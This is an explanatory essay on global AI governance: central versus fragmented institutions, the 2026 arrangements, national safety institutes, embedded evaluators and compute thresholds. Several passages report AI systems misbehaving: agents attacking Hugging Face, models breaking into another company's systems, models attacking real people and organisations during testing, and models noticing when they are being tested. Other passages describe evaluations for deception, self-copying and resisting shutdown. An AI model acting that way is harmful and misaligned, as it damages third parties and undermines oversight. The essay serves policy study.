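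Public funds for access remain small. In 2024, the UN's advisory body on AI recommended a global fund to help countries that lack computing power and expertise. In February 2025, at the summit in France, a group of governments, foundations and companies launched Current AI, a partnership for AI in the public interest. Its initial funding was $400 million, about 1/1,200 of one year's payment in the Windfall Clause's example.

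## One central body or many overlapping ones

Together, the 2023 proposals called for a scientific panel, a certifier, inspectors, a laboratory and a fund. One organisation could do all of this, or several could share the work. Three researchers who had proposed new central agencies to the UN in 2019 examined a year later whether centralising was wise, using the history of trade, climate and weapons agreements as evidence.

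Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, defined centralisation as the degree to which one global institution coordinates, oversees or regulates a set of AI issues. Trade is highly centralised because the WTO administers most of its rules, while the environment is governed by hundreds of separate agreements. Such a network of overlapping regimes on one issue, with no single body in charge, is called a regime complex. Cihon and colleagues didn't specify whether a central AI body should cover everything or, for example, only the most dangerous uses, such as autonomous weapons, or only the hardware.

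### What older regimes suggest

A central body has more power over its members and over other organisations than several overlapping ones. WTO members must treat one another's trade equally, and the WTO's formidable record has led negotiators of environmental treaties to avoid trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. No environmental body has comparable authority. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol encouraged companies to replace ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took almost three decades to agree on an amendment to address the problem.

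The WTO case supports centralisation less than it seems to, because the WTO's strength led to weaker environmental treaties. An AI agency founded to prevent catastrophes might similarly weaken efforts to share the technology's benefits, so its mandate would matter as much as its strength.

One body is also cheaper to run and easier to attend. Governments that join many environmental agreements pay for travel, reports and staff for each one, which is hardest for poorer countries. Cihon and colleagues saw the same problem starting in AI, where meetings were held at the same time in different parts of the world and every organisation needed its own machine learning experts. The cost falls heavily on campaign groups, and if they can't afford to attend, nobody is there to challenge the companies.

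However, central bodies take a long time to set up. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to come into force. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to cut tariffs by 26 per cent under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. The Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, took 91 months to cut them by 38 per cent among 125 parties. But both sets of tariff talks took place under the same agreement, so they are better evidence that large memberships slow negotiations than that centralisation does, and a central AI body with ten members might move quickly.

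Cihon and colleagues expected negotiations over AI to be slow because a few states have much larger stakes in it than the rest, and because companies know far more about it than governments do. While states negotiated, the leading developers could in practice decide what counted as acceptable.

A central body may be brittle. Companies can influence policy more easily when they have only one organisation to lobby, and critics accused the World Health Organization of undue corporate influence during the 2009 flu pandemic. Having many bodies doesn't solve this, since a powerful company can send people to all of them and a small charity can't. A central body can also be hard to reform, as the International Labour Organization found when it struggled to change its procedures in the 1990s. If a famous AI agency failed publicly, governments might lose interest in a better one, whereas a regime complex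 fails completely only if all its parts fail at once. States can make a central body less brittle by renegotiating its rules at fixed intervals or giving them an expiry date.

Central bodies also face a choice between breadth (many members) and depth (strict rules). The negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement expected the US Senate to reject a binding climate treaty, so they settled for a system with few legal obligations, in which countries pledge cuts and review progress. This let the president join on his own authority, but the United States later withdrew. A fragmented system gives reluctant powers smaller agreements to join. Some scholars think the US-led Asia-Pacific Partnership on climate helped in this way by winning non-binding commitments from countries not bound by the Kyoto Protocol's limits.

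The last two considerations could favour either side. Forum shopping means moving an issue to whichever organisation is most likely to give the desired answer. Developed countries wanted stronger protection for patents and copyrights, so they resisted discussing the subject in the UN's trade and development body. They pushed it to the UN's intellectual property organisation and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. But when the campaign against landmines stalled in one set of UN talks, its supporters left to start another and won the Ottawa Treaty. Opponents of autonomous weapons have threatened to do the same.

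A single body makes coordination easier, although separate bodies sometimes organise themselves. The WTO, for example, grew over decades out of the 1947 tariff agreement and many regional and sectoral treaties. Some scholars prefer a "polycentric" system with many centres, because different bodies can experiment and learn from each other. Cihon and colleagues doubted that this market of institutions would work freely for AI, since a few countries control most of the computing power and expertise and can choose which ones to take part in.

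### The advice of 2020

Cihon and colleagues concluded that the result of centralising would depend on the design. They favoured an adaptable organisation with real power and a manageable mandate, perhaps with modules that states could add over time. A badly designed one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation", because it might stay in place despite being ineffective and block better efforts.

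They also expected AI governance to remain fragmented for the time being and wanted somebody to check how well it worked. Their plan had three parts:

- Conflict: do the principles and rules of different bodies contradict each other?
- Coordination: do the bodies take steps to complement each other?
- Catalyst: does the network fill gaps in governance on its own initiative?

Researchers could survey officials and experts, map how the bodies cite one another, and use software to look for contradictions between their documents. The OECD's AI observatory or the board of UN agency heads could then review the results regularly, so that states could decide whether to centralise further.

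Cihon and colleagues also warned that the problem might be geopolitical, in which case a new structure would solve little. The International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the WTO are powerful central bodies, but they had American support and may simply have reflected American power. States with a technological lead had mostly opposed bans on autonomous weapons and a convention on cyberwar. A central AI body could leave those conflicts unresolved and add a layer of bureaucracy.

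Waiting has a drawback that the monitoring plan doesn't address. Maas (2024), in *Crafting International Institutions for Advanced AI*, a talk four years after the paper, described the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life nobody knows enough to regulate it well, and by the time people do, powerful interests depend on it. The American diplomat George Kennan proposed an international environmental agency in 1970, and environmental law is still fragmented. Maas also gave examples of lawyers who moved too early, such as those who debated a treaty for the centre of the Earth in the 1950s. Through monitoring, governments would learn when fragmentation had failed, but perhaps only after the leading countries and companies had settled into it.

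### One body or several in the 2023 proposals

Most of the 2023 calls proposed one body and didn't discuss how it would fit with others. Ho and colleagues came closest to a full system with their four institutions, but they left open whether existing organisations could do the work. They also made a point missing from the 2020 paper, that a small club of like-minded states can decide faster but may find it harder to recruit other countries later.

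Maas co-wrote the 2020 paper, and his review with Villalobos for the Institute for Law & AI still lists centralisation among the open questions. They mention a middle course, in which one or more new institutions would direct the AI work of many existing ones. They also ask whether a body should have a dual mandate like the IAEA's, and suggest combinations to study, such as an institution that controls exports, limits the spread of dangerous AI and decides who gets access to it. A dual mandate gives an agency something to offer countries in return for inspections, but it can also make the agency reluctant to criticise a technology it promotes.

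Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the company Inflection AI, were the most explicit advocates of several bodies at once. In *The AI power paradox* they called for at least three overlapping regimes with different powers and participants. One was the scientific panel, and another would manage the rivalry between the United States and China. In the latter, a third party would propose and police limits for both countries, perhaps using arms control methods, and would concentrate on chips and data centres.

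The remaining regime, a Geotechnology Stability Board, would handle emergencies. Bremmer and Suleyman modelled it on the Financial Stability Board, where central bankers, finance ministries and regulators look for weaknesses in the global financial system and coordinate a response. The AI version would pool expertise to prevent or respond to crises, and would deal directly with the largest companies. It would also have a much stronger power than assessing and coordinating. If someone put an extremely dangerous model on the internet, the board could take it down or tell national authorities to do so.

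Bremmer and Suleyman proposed that companies take part in summits and sign agreements, while states keep the final veto. They argued that governments neither understand nor control AI, so rules made without the companies would fail. They also told governments to guard against capture by the companies. Suleyman's own company had an obvious interest in being included, which is a reason to want more detail than they gave on how governments would do this.

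One of the main advantages of having several bodies is that each can include only the countries it needs. Bremmer and Suleyman's design gives this up, because they wanted every regime to be universal, with the support of all the main AI players. They thought a single uncontrolled model anywhere could do enormous damage. Each of their three bodies would therefore have to separately overcome the trade-off between broad membership and deep commitments.

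### The debate since 2023

Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in March 2024, thought that the search for a single institution had faded less than a year after the OpenAI post. They predicted a regime complex that would build scientific understanding, set standards, share benefits and protect collective security. They gave three reasons to welcome it. Different bodies could make progress on different problems at the same time, each could choose its members to suit its subject, and governments could start with informal agreements while treaties were out of reach.

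Klein and Patrick listed two disadvantages, incoherence between bodies and the chance for rivals to shop for forums or found competing ones. The 2020 paper also contains both points and applies the concept to AI, though Klein and Patrick wrote that few analysts had explicitly done this. They went further on remedies, arguing that countries should agree on shared principles at the start and include rivals where possible. They approved of Britain's decision to invite China to Bletchley.

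Klein and Patrick gave climate change as an example of a regime complex and cyberspace as a warning. The climate complex includes the UN climate convention, the IPCC, the Green Climate Fund, development banks and a coalition of cities. In cyberspace, disagreement among the major powers has left governance extremely fragmented. They did not settle whether AI governance would look more like that of climate change or cyberspace, but their account of American, European and Chinese differences over the internet suggests cyberspace.

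Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, made the fuller case against a central body, citing a follow-up article by Cihon, Maas and Kemp on brittleness. They described the existing arrangement as a weak regime complex, in which most bodies work separately and nobody has much authority. The G20's large economies all support fairness in AI, for example, but the European Union puts this into practice by banning facial recognition technologies, while China permits software that recognises ethnicity. All 193 UNESCO members supported its 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, but fewer than a quarter had worked with the agency on implementation by early 2023.

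Roberts and colleagues thought a new central agency would face two sets of obstacles. States see AI as a source of military and economic advantage, so they don't trust each other's promises. International organisations are also less effective than they were in the 1950s because they have more members, harder problems and overlapping mandates. An IAEA for AI would need unprecedented access to private companies, which would have strong commercial reasons to capture the agency. Founding several specialised bodies would be more realistic but could fragment authority further.

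They recommended improving the existing bodies, beginning with expert information that all of them could share. The OECD could provide it for the time being, under the kind of G20 mandate it already has for international tax, to make up for its narrow membership. Their main precedent was climate policy after the failed Copenhagen conference of 2009, when governments stopped relying on one grand bargain and encouraged action by cities, companies and individual states.

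The climate precedent fits some AI harms better than others. Bremmer and Suleyman pointed out that everyone's efforts against climate change add up, whereas AI safety is limited by the least careful developer. Emissions cuts by half the world's countries would help the climate, but if only half controlled dangerous AI models, a developer in another country could still release one. A loose network could therefore be useful for bias, privacy or technical standards, where each country's efforts benefit its own people. It would do much less about models that could help make weapons, for which the case for common, binding rules is strongest.

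Advocates of central authority have held roughly this position since. Scholefield and colleagues list the papers by Klein and Patrick and by Roberts and colleagues among the proposals they reviewed, but share the view of many researchers that voluntary commitments and broad principles are insufficient for advanced AI. Their treaty would set rules centrally and have national institutes enforce them, rather than create one world agency. A draft treaty by Tolga Bilge would go further, allowing training above a certain size only at a joint laboratory.

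The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Canadian think tank the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), sorts AI development by risk, according to a summary by Scholefield and colleagues. A joint international laboratory would take over work above a "tolerable" level of risk, and nobody could do work above an "unacceptable" level until adequate controls existed.

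A framework convention is a broad treaty to which states later add protocols with specific duties, as they did for climate change. It comes close to the modular central body that Cihon and colleagues preferred, because states can join the whole and argue about the parts separately. Its weakness is that states can sign the framework and never agree on a strict protocol. According to Maas and Villalobos's review, Whitfield proposed a UN framework convention on AI before the CIGI version, with an inspectorate, a parliamentary assembly and a scientific panel under it.

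In his talk, Maas presented the choice between one organisation and many as still open. He quoted the scholars Karen Alter and Kal Raustiala, who found that an encompassing regime might be more efficient but that states rarely adopt one. The Institute for Law & AI's book *Architectures of Global AI Governance* adds that many approaches will be too static unless they adapt to changes in AI, international law and the regime complex itself.

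### The arrangement of 2026

States have not founded a central body. Besides the national safety institutes, the main arrangements in October 2026 are the following.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | What it does | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue and scientific panel | All 193 UN members | Yearly discussion of the panel's findings | None |
| OECD, merged with the Global Partnership on AI | 44 countries | Principles, definitions, tracking of incidents | Non-binding |
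| G7 Hiroshima process | G7 members | Principles and a code of conduct for advanced AI developers | Voluntary |
| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify it | Protection of human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Binding on those states |
| EU AI Act | EU members and companies that sell there | Stricter rules for riskier systems, with fines | Binding |
| US-China dialogue | The two governments | Talks and a channel for AI incidents | None announced |
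| White House accord | The US president and six companies | Internal controls and outside auditors | Voluntary |

The last two are only weeks old. The United States announced the dialogue on 25 September, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Four days later, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the accord, which also provides for a committee on each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

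Fragmentation has persisted, as predicted. That was the safest prediction, since the UN, the OECD and others were already working on AI separately in 2020. There are now more bodies, and the newest arrangements bypass the existing ones. The United States has shaped much of this. It objected to the scientific panel in 2019, rejected centralised governance at the UN in 2025, and made its own arrangements with China and with companies in 2026. Cihon and colleagues' warning that the problem might be geopolitical has held up better than any of their six considerations, because no design would have secured American participation in a strong central body during those years.

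The table shows only half of the trade-off between breadth and depth. The forum that includes every country has no power to make rules, and the strictest law applies to one region. But narrow membership hasn't guaranteed strict rules, since the dialogue has two members and the accord has seven parties, and neither is binding. Cihon and colleagues were right that a body that included every country would probably have little power, but excluding countries only helps if the remaining ones are willing to bind themselves.

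Their expectation about speed has held for the UN. Its advisory body began work in 2023, and the first Global Dialogue met nearly three years later, in July 2026. Washington and Beijing could announce theirs after one summit. But speed seems to depend on legal force as well as the number of members. The EU has a central legislator and only 27 members, yet it postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Council of Europe adopted its convention in 2024, but Roberts and colleagues had cautioned that its members usually ratify slowly and that countries left out of the drafting have refused to join earlier conventions.

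Cihon and colleagues did not say whether forum shopping would help or hurt, so their view is hard to test against events. They did observe that success at it depends on power, which has proved true. The United States has been able to choose between the G7, the OECD, bilateral talks and a domestic accord. China has emphasised the UN, where most developing countries are, but the UN could not bring about the dialogue with Washington. Leading companies also choose their venues. Cihon and colleagues noticed in 2020 that these companies sent people to the OECD's expert group but seemed to give UN meetings less priority. Altman and Dario Amodei have since addressed the Security Council, but the commitments their companies signed in September were to the White House.

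The answers to the paper's monitoring questions are mixed. Some bodies have coordinated. The Global Partnership joined the OECD, the G7 process drew on work by both, and the Global Dialogue takes its subject from the scientific panel. Optimists hoped for this kind of self-organisation, but it has mostly linked advisory bodies. Binding European rules conflict with voluntary American ones, so a company has different duties in different markets. Even the US-China dialogue has two names. China's statement calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and leaves out superintelligence, as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

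Participation is probably as unequal as they predicted. Apart from the UN's Dialogue and panel, every arrangement in the table either excludes most developing countries or is likely to include few of them. Maas and Villalobos cite research on a "paradox of participation", in which organisers invite people from poorer countries without giving them the resources to take part properly. Attending a central body might cost these countries less, but nobody has tested this for AI. The claims about brittleness and capture are also untested, because no central AI body exists.

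In 2020 Cihon and colleagues wrote that international law did not clearly cover cyberwarfare with AI or machines able to outperform people at every task. The European rules on large models now partly address such machines, but only within the European market, and the channel between Washington and Beijing may help if a cyberattack by an AI system crosses a border. Neither the rules nor the channel limits what a government may build. Cihon and colleagues also asked whether the network would fill such gaps before they caused harm. The dialogue and the accord came about two months after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems, so they look more like a reaction than foresight.

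## National safety institutes and their network

An AI safety institute is a government organisation that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. Britain and the United States each announced one around the time of the Bletchley summit in November 2023, and by September 2024 ten countries and the European Union belonged to a network of these institutes. Few of the 2023 proposals for international AI institutions had described anything similar, although people in Britain had been calling for a national body to examine AI since 2016.

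### From a taskforce to an institute

The British government created a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 to build the first team inside a G7 government that could evaluate the most advanced models, according to Markson's *New AI Safety Institute seeks to 'prevent surprise from unexpected advances'*. In June it made Ian Hogarth the chair, two months after he proposed his international "Island". The group became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. The Prime Minister announced on 26 October that it would become the AI Safety Institute, according to technology secretary Donelan's letter to a parliamentary committee, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023). The institute opened a week later, on the second day of the summit, with Hogarth still as chair.

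The Taskforce had also looked for uses of AI in public services and tried to strengthen Britain's AI capabilities. Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that those jobs stayed in the ministry. The institute therefore avoided a dual mandate like the IAEA's.

Its mission, in the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from unexpected advances in AI. It would evaluate models, do safety research, and pass information between companies, governments and the public. The first evaluations would cover four subjects:

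- whether a model could help someone commit cybercrime or make a weapon;
- effects on society, such as bias, manipulation and loss of privacy;
- whether attackers could get around a model's safeguards or steal it;
- abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving people or copying itself.

The UK government gave two reasons for doing this work itself. First, companies were running most evaluations of the leading models, and outsiders couldn't verify the results. Second, tests that bear on national security require secret knowledge that only governments have. But the institute would not be a regulator, would not declare any system safe, and would have no say over whether a company released a model.

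The United States put its institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency that develops measurement standards. Singapore also set up a national body to test AI, according to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*. In 2024 OpenAI promised the American institute early access to its next model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*.

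The network formed in the same year. In September 2024 Belfield listed its members as Britain, the United States, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Italy and the EU's AI Office. China had committed to founding an institute but was not a member, and it wasn't clear which Chinese organisation would take the role. Belfield hoped the network would grow into the international agency he had proposed, but it started as a group made up of the United States and its allies and partners.

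### Earlier versions of the idea

Geoff Mulgan, who co-designed the Global AI Observatory in 2023, had proposed a national body in 2016, when he ran the innovation foundation Nesta. *A machine intelligence commission for the UK*, which began as a talk that year, called for a public institution able to "interrogate, inspect and influence" new technology. Mulgan thought the public would trust AI only if such a body existed. He cited the regulation of human fertilisation, biotechnology and energy as good examples, and genetically modified crops and personal health data as bad ones, where distrust had held back progress.

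According to Nesta, Mulgan's proposed commission was to have some formal powers to investigate and act. The same year, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) called for a standing advisory commission on AI. The government later founded the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which Nesta presented as its own proposal being carried out. This overstated the similarity, because the centre was an advisory body and could not compel companies to give it information. Mulgan's commission would have had more power than the AI Safety Institute, but his proposal covered algorithms and data in general and did not single out the most capable models.

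The closest antecedent was *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), by Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They argued that new AI systems kept surprising governments because officials had too little information about them, and that convening experts each time was too slow. They wanted governments to repeatedly measure what AI systems could do, to track changes.

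Whittlestone and Clark took a test of facial recognition as their model. In 2018 a research project called Gender Shades found that commercial systems from IBM, Microsoft and others performed unevenly across genders and skin types, and IBM updated its product in response. In 2019 NIST tested more than a hundred systems, found significant differences between demographic groups, and published about 1,200 pages of technical analysis showing which systems had which problems. Whittlestone and Clark wanted such tests to run continuously, because companies keep updating their products and a single audit soon goes out of date.

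They thought governments should run this work themselves and hire outsiders only for parts of it. Officials would then get results that fitted their decisions, the civil service would gain people who understood the technology, and the same tools could be reused for new purposes. They advised starting with small pilot projects for departments that needed the answers, since a measurement body with no link to policymakers would be useless.

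The British institute followed much of Whittlestone and Clark's plan. It was in-house, it hired technical staff, and its stated purposes included giving early warning, as they had proposed. The idea may have reached the government through Matt Clifford, whom they thanked for comments and who later helped prepare the Bletchley summit. But a government surprised by ChatGPT could have decided on its own that it needed people who could test such systems.

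The designs give testers different access. In a footnote, Whittlestone and Clark ruled out privileged access to companies' systems, expecting governments to examine what an ordinary customer could buy. The institute tests models before anyone can buy them. Earlier access gives officials time to prepare for a dangerous ability, but the company has to agree to the testing. A government that buys access like any other customer is harder to shut out, but it learns nothing about a model that a company uses only internally.

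The subjects also differ. Most of the 2021 examples concerned bias, research funding and national competitiveness. Whittlestone and Clark mentioned AI that could attack software on its own, and they suggested tracking who used large amounts of compute to predict who would soon have highly capable systems. But they did not propose testing whether an unreleased model could help make a weapon.

### Why governments built this one

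A national institute needs no treaty, and a government can pay for it from its own budget and staff it as it likes. The British government went from announcing a taskforce to opening an institute in about seven months, whereas the UN took nearly two years to go from its advisory body's first work to a resolution creating the scientific panel. The United States also had nothing to object to, since the institutes gave no foreign official authority over an American company.

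Secrecy also favored national institutes over an international body. Testing whether a model can help build a biological weapon requires knowing what would help, and no government would give that knowledge to an international inspectorate with staff from rival states. The AI Safety Project proposed by Ho and colleagues would have pooled safety research among countries, but weapons-related tests are much harder to share.

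Companies also had reasons to cooperate. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* lists Google DeepMind among the partners. A company that gave the institute a model got free testing by specialists, some of whom could draw on classified knowledge, and still made the final decision on release. The government also thought an institute could pass companies information that competition law stops them from sharing directly with each other.

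All of this made the institutes easy to found, but it also meant that no company had to let them in.

### Testing, new names and a narrower job

Almost eight months after the Taskforce started work, the UK AI Safety Institute reported that it had begun testing advanced models before deployment. It also housed the secretariat for Bengio's International AI Safety Report. In October 2026 it was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Muncaster (2026) reported in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that models from Anthropic and OpenAI attacked "real people and organizations" during the institute's testing.

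In February 2025 the British body became the AI Security Institute (Longterm Wiki, *UK AI Safety Institute*). The government said the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. That June the US Department of Commerce also dropped "safety" from its institute's name, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The British change removed much of the work on societal effects, the second subject on the 2023 list. One defence is that universities and charities can measure bias, while only the state can run tests that need secret knowledge. The government had also named several outside groups working on societal effects when it founded the institute. But those groups have no special access to unreleased models, and companies have less reason to open their systems to a critic than to a ministry. Whittlestone and Clark had warned that if governments left measurement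 to others, industry would evaluate its own systems.

### Access that others can withdraw

According to reports in September 2026, the institute would not get to test new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Kelly (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. The White House had reportedly asked both companies to withhold their models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. In a letter that month, the institute said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model.

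The British government never confirmed a wider loss of access. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that talks with the United States had made him confident of testing the latest generation of AI models. But he added, according to The Indian Express, that "when you're reliant on someone else's technology", you have to be realistic about how permanent any outcome is.

If the reports are right, the obstacle in this case was a friendly government, whereas critics of voluntary testing had mostly worried that a company would refuse. Obstruction by a government is a bigger problem for the network. Its members can share methods without Washington's help, but most of the leading models are American, so the United States can decide which of its partners see them. An inspector under a treaty would have a right of access and could complain if it were denied.

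The institutes' lack of power to stop a release is easier to defend. Evaluators can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it's absent, so a veto would rest on shaky science. A government can also add a veto later. Belfield described a gradual route in which companies first have to share their own test results, then independent bodies such as the institutes run the tests, and eventually a regulator decides on release. Each step needs only domestic law, but the route would not help a country like Britain much, since its regulator could block sales there but not development in California.

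Another criticism is that testing a finished model shortly before release is inadequate. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons. A model may do serious damage while a company is using it internally. Many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model doesn't cover. And models can sometimes tell that someone is testing them. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, pointed out that the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, arose much earlier in development than the stage at which such tests take place. Apollo has a commercial interest in the alternative it recommends, but the Hugging Face case supports its point.

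### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic promised to let embedded evaluators work inside the company with roughly an employee's access, so that they could watch training, talk to staff and report incidents. Sam Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same.

Six days later, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as a partner. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic admitted that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

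The terms became clearer in October, when six employees of METR, the non-profit that tests AI agents, received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Customer data, legally privileged material and the model's architecture stayed off limits, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic has three levels of access:

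| Level | What evaluators see | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio, on biological and chemical risks) | Material for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Second | More information | Findings without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute in public |
| Third (METR) | Roughly what an employee sees | Much the same as at the second level |

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. This looks like a concession, because Reuters had reported earlier that week that both companies wanted significant control over what reviewers published.

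OpenAI moved later and offered less. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them. On 16 November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo would look for models that work covertly against their developers, and METR would examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce would look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire would analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, according to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

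OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for reasons such as security or intellectual property, and it chooses which staff Apollo can interview. Transluce has access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reported these terms in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), but others reached a similar view. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, welcomed the choice of assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) but thought the terms broke the September pledge. OpenAI had anticipated such doubts, calling this a first phase and saying assessors would get source code, training data and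 unfinished versions of models where an evaluation needed them.

Access also achieves little without enough people to use it. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated at OpenAI. They had two days on site at first and six in total. Because there was so much material, they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they rated as significantly worse than a human researcher's. According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident. Six METR employees working full-time at Anthropic should do better, but a government institute with dozens of technical staff would have more people.

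Embedding evaluators addresses Apollo's complaint about timing, but it is still voluntary, and the company chooses its examiner. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold the company's equity or depend on it financially. Accenture is probably too large to depend on Anthropic, but the two have run a joint business group since December 2025, and Anthropic will pay for the evaluation work directly. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

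Whittlestone and Clark predicted in 2021 that if governments didn't build their own capacity to measure AI, companies would fund bodies that measured it to suit commercial interests. Clark's company, Anthropic, is now paying METR, one of its evaluators, although METR doesn't fit the prediction well because it has the right to publish. Whittlestone and Clark proposed that governments set the questions and hire outside specialists to answer them. METR could then do the same work, but Anthropic and OpenAI would not decide whether to invite it.

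## The object of regulation in 2023: frontier models, compute thresholds and capability tests

The safety institutes and the embedded evaluators examine specific models for specific abilities. People who designed international AI bodies before 2023 rarely had such a specific target in mind. An agency that inspects or licenses needs a specific target because companies have to know in advance whether a rule applies to them.

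### What the earlier designs would have governed

Some designs covered AI in general, such as Erdélyi and Goldsmith's proposed organisation for recommending standards. Cihon and colleagues noted in 2020 that AI had no settled definition. They defined it as any machine system that functions "appropriately and with foresight in its environment", which would include a chess program. They didn't think the lack of agreement mattered much, since governments run energy and environment ministries without agreeing on exactly what those terms cover. That is a fair reply for a forum or coordinating body, but a body that issues permits needs a clearer definition so that companies know whether they must apply.

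Weapons were easier to define, and Chesterman's narrow red line against autonomous weapons is fairly clear, but it covers almost nothing AI companies were building.

Other authors worried about a future machine more capable than people, which Cihon and colleagues called "high-level machine intelligence". A rule about such machines would take effect only once one existed, and a developer couldn't tell whether its next project would produce one. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel argued that there was no clear line between narrow and general AI. *Regulation and AI Risk*, a wiki entry on the forum LessWrong by Kaj_Sotala, Niremetal and John_Maxwell, said that several authors wanted to regulate AI research but were vague on the details.

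### Frontier models

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defined frontier AI as highly capable foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Developers train foundation models on broad data and can adapt them to many tasks, so the definition excludes narrow systems, even dangerous ones. A program that only searches for toxic molecules is excluded because its makers can foresee the harm, and more targeted laws can deal with it.

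The word "could" lets the rules apply before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues thought that no 2023 model had dangerous abilities yet, but that regulators should assume the next generation might. Their examples of these abilities included helping a non-expert make a new biological weapon and evading human control by deception. They wanted to regulate frontier models because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and copies spread quickly.

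Some of the 24 authors preferred a different definition, under which frontier development is any attempt to create novel and broad abilities. If the definition depends on danger, a regulator must judge how dangerous a planned model might be before knowing whether it has authority over that model, while a definition based on novelty also covers harmless advances. The paper acknowledges that its definition isn't precise enough for a law.

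### Compute thresholds

One option in the paper is to treat any foundation model trained with more than a set amount of compute, such as 10^26 FLOP, as potentially dangerous. In 2023, the compute for a run of that size would have cost roughly $100 million or more. Companies plan their compute carefully, so they would know beforehand whether the rule applied. Anyone who could afford such a run could probably also afford to comply, and small laboratories and universities would know they were exempt.

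Anderljung and colleagues also considered exempting every model likely to perform worse than one already shown to be safe. The exemption would cover more models as regulators learned more. But a smaller model with a better algorithm might have abilities that the larger model shown to be safe lacked, and the regulator would need the company's secrets to find out.

A compute threshold is easy to measure but hard to choose. A line at 10^26 FLOP probably exempted every model on sale in 2023, whereas the ban proposed for MAGIC would have started at 10^24. Supporters of the two thresholds disagreed about whether existing models were already too dangerous to leave unregulated. OpenAI's proposal of May 2023 also exempted less capable models, and the blog Jabberwocking called it "pie in the sky" because the only systems left to regulate were perhaps twenty years away.

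### Capability evaluations

Developers already tested their models for bias, truthfulness and offensive language. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proposed two kinds of tests for harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model is able to cause such harm, and alignment evaluations test whether it tends to, for instance by resisting shutdown or pursuing goals that nobody gave it. They list nine dangerous capabilities, including carrying out cyberattacks, deceiving people, acquiring weapons, and self-copying while paying for its own computers.

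Their rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if it was capable enough to cause extreme harm, assuming someone misused it or it had harmful goals. To release such a model, a company would need very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence that the model behaved as intended.

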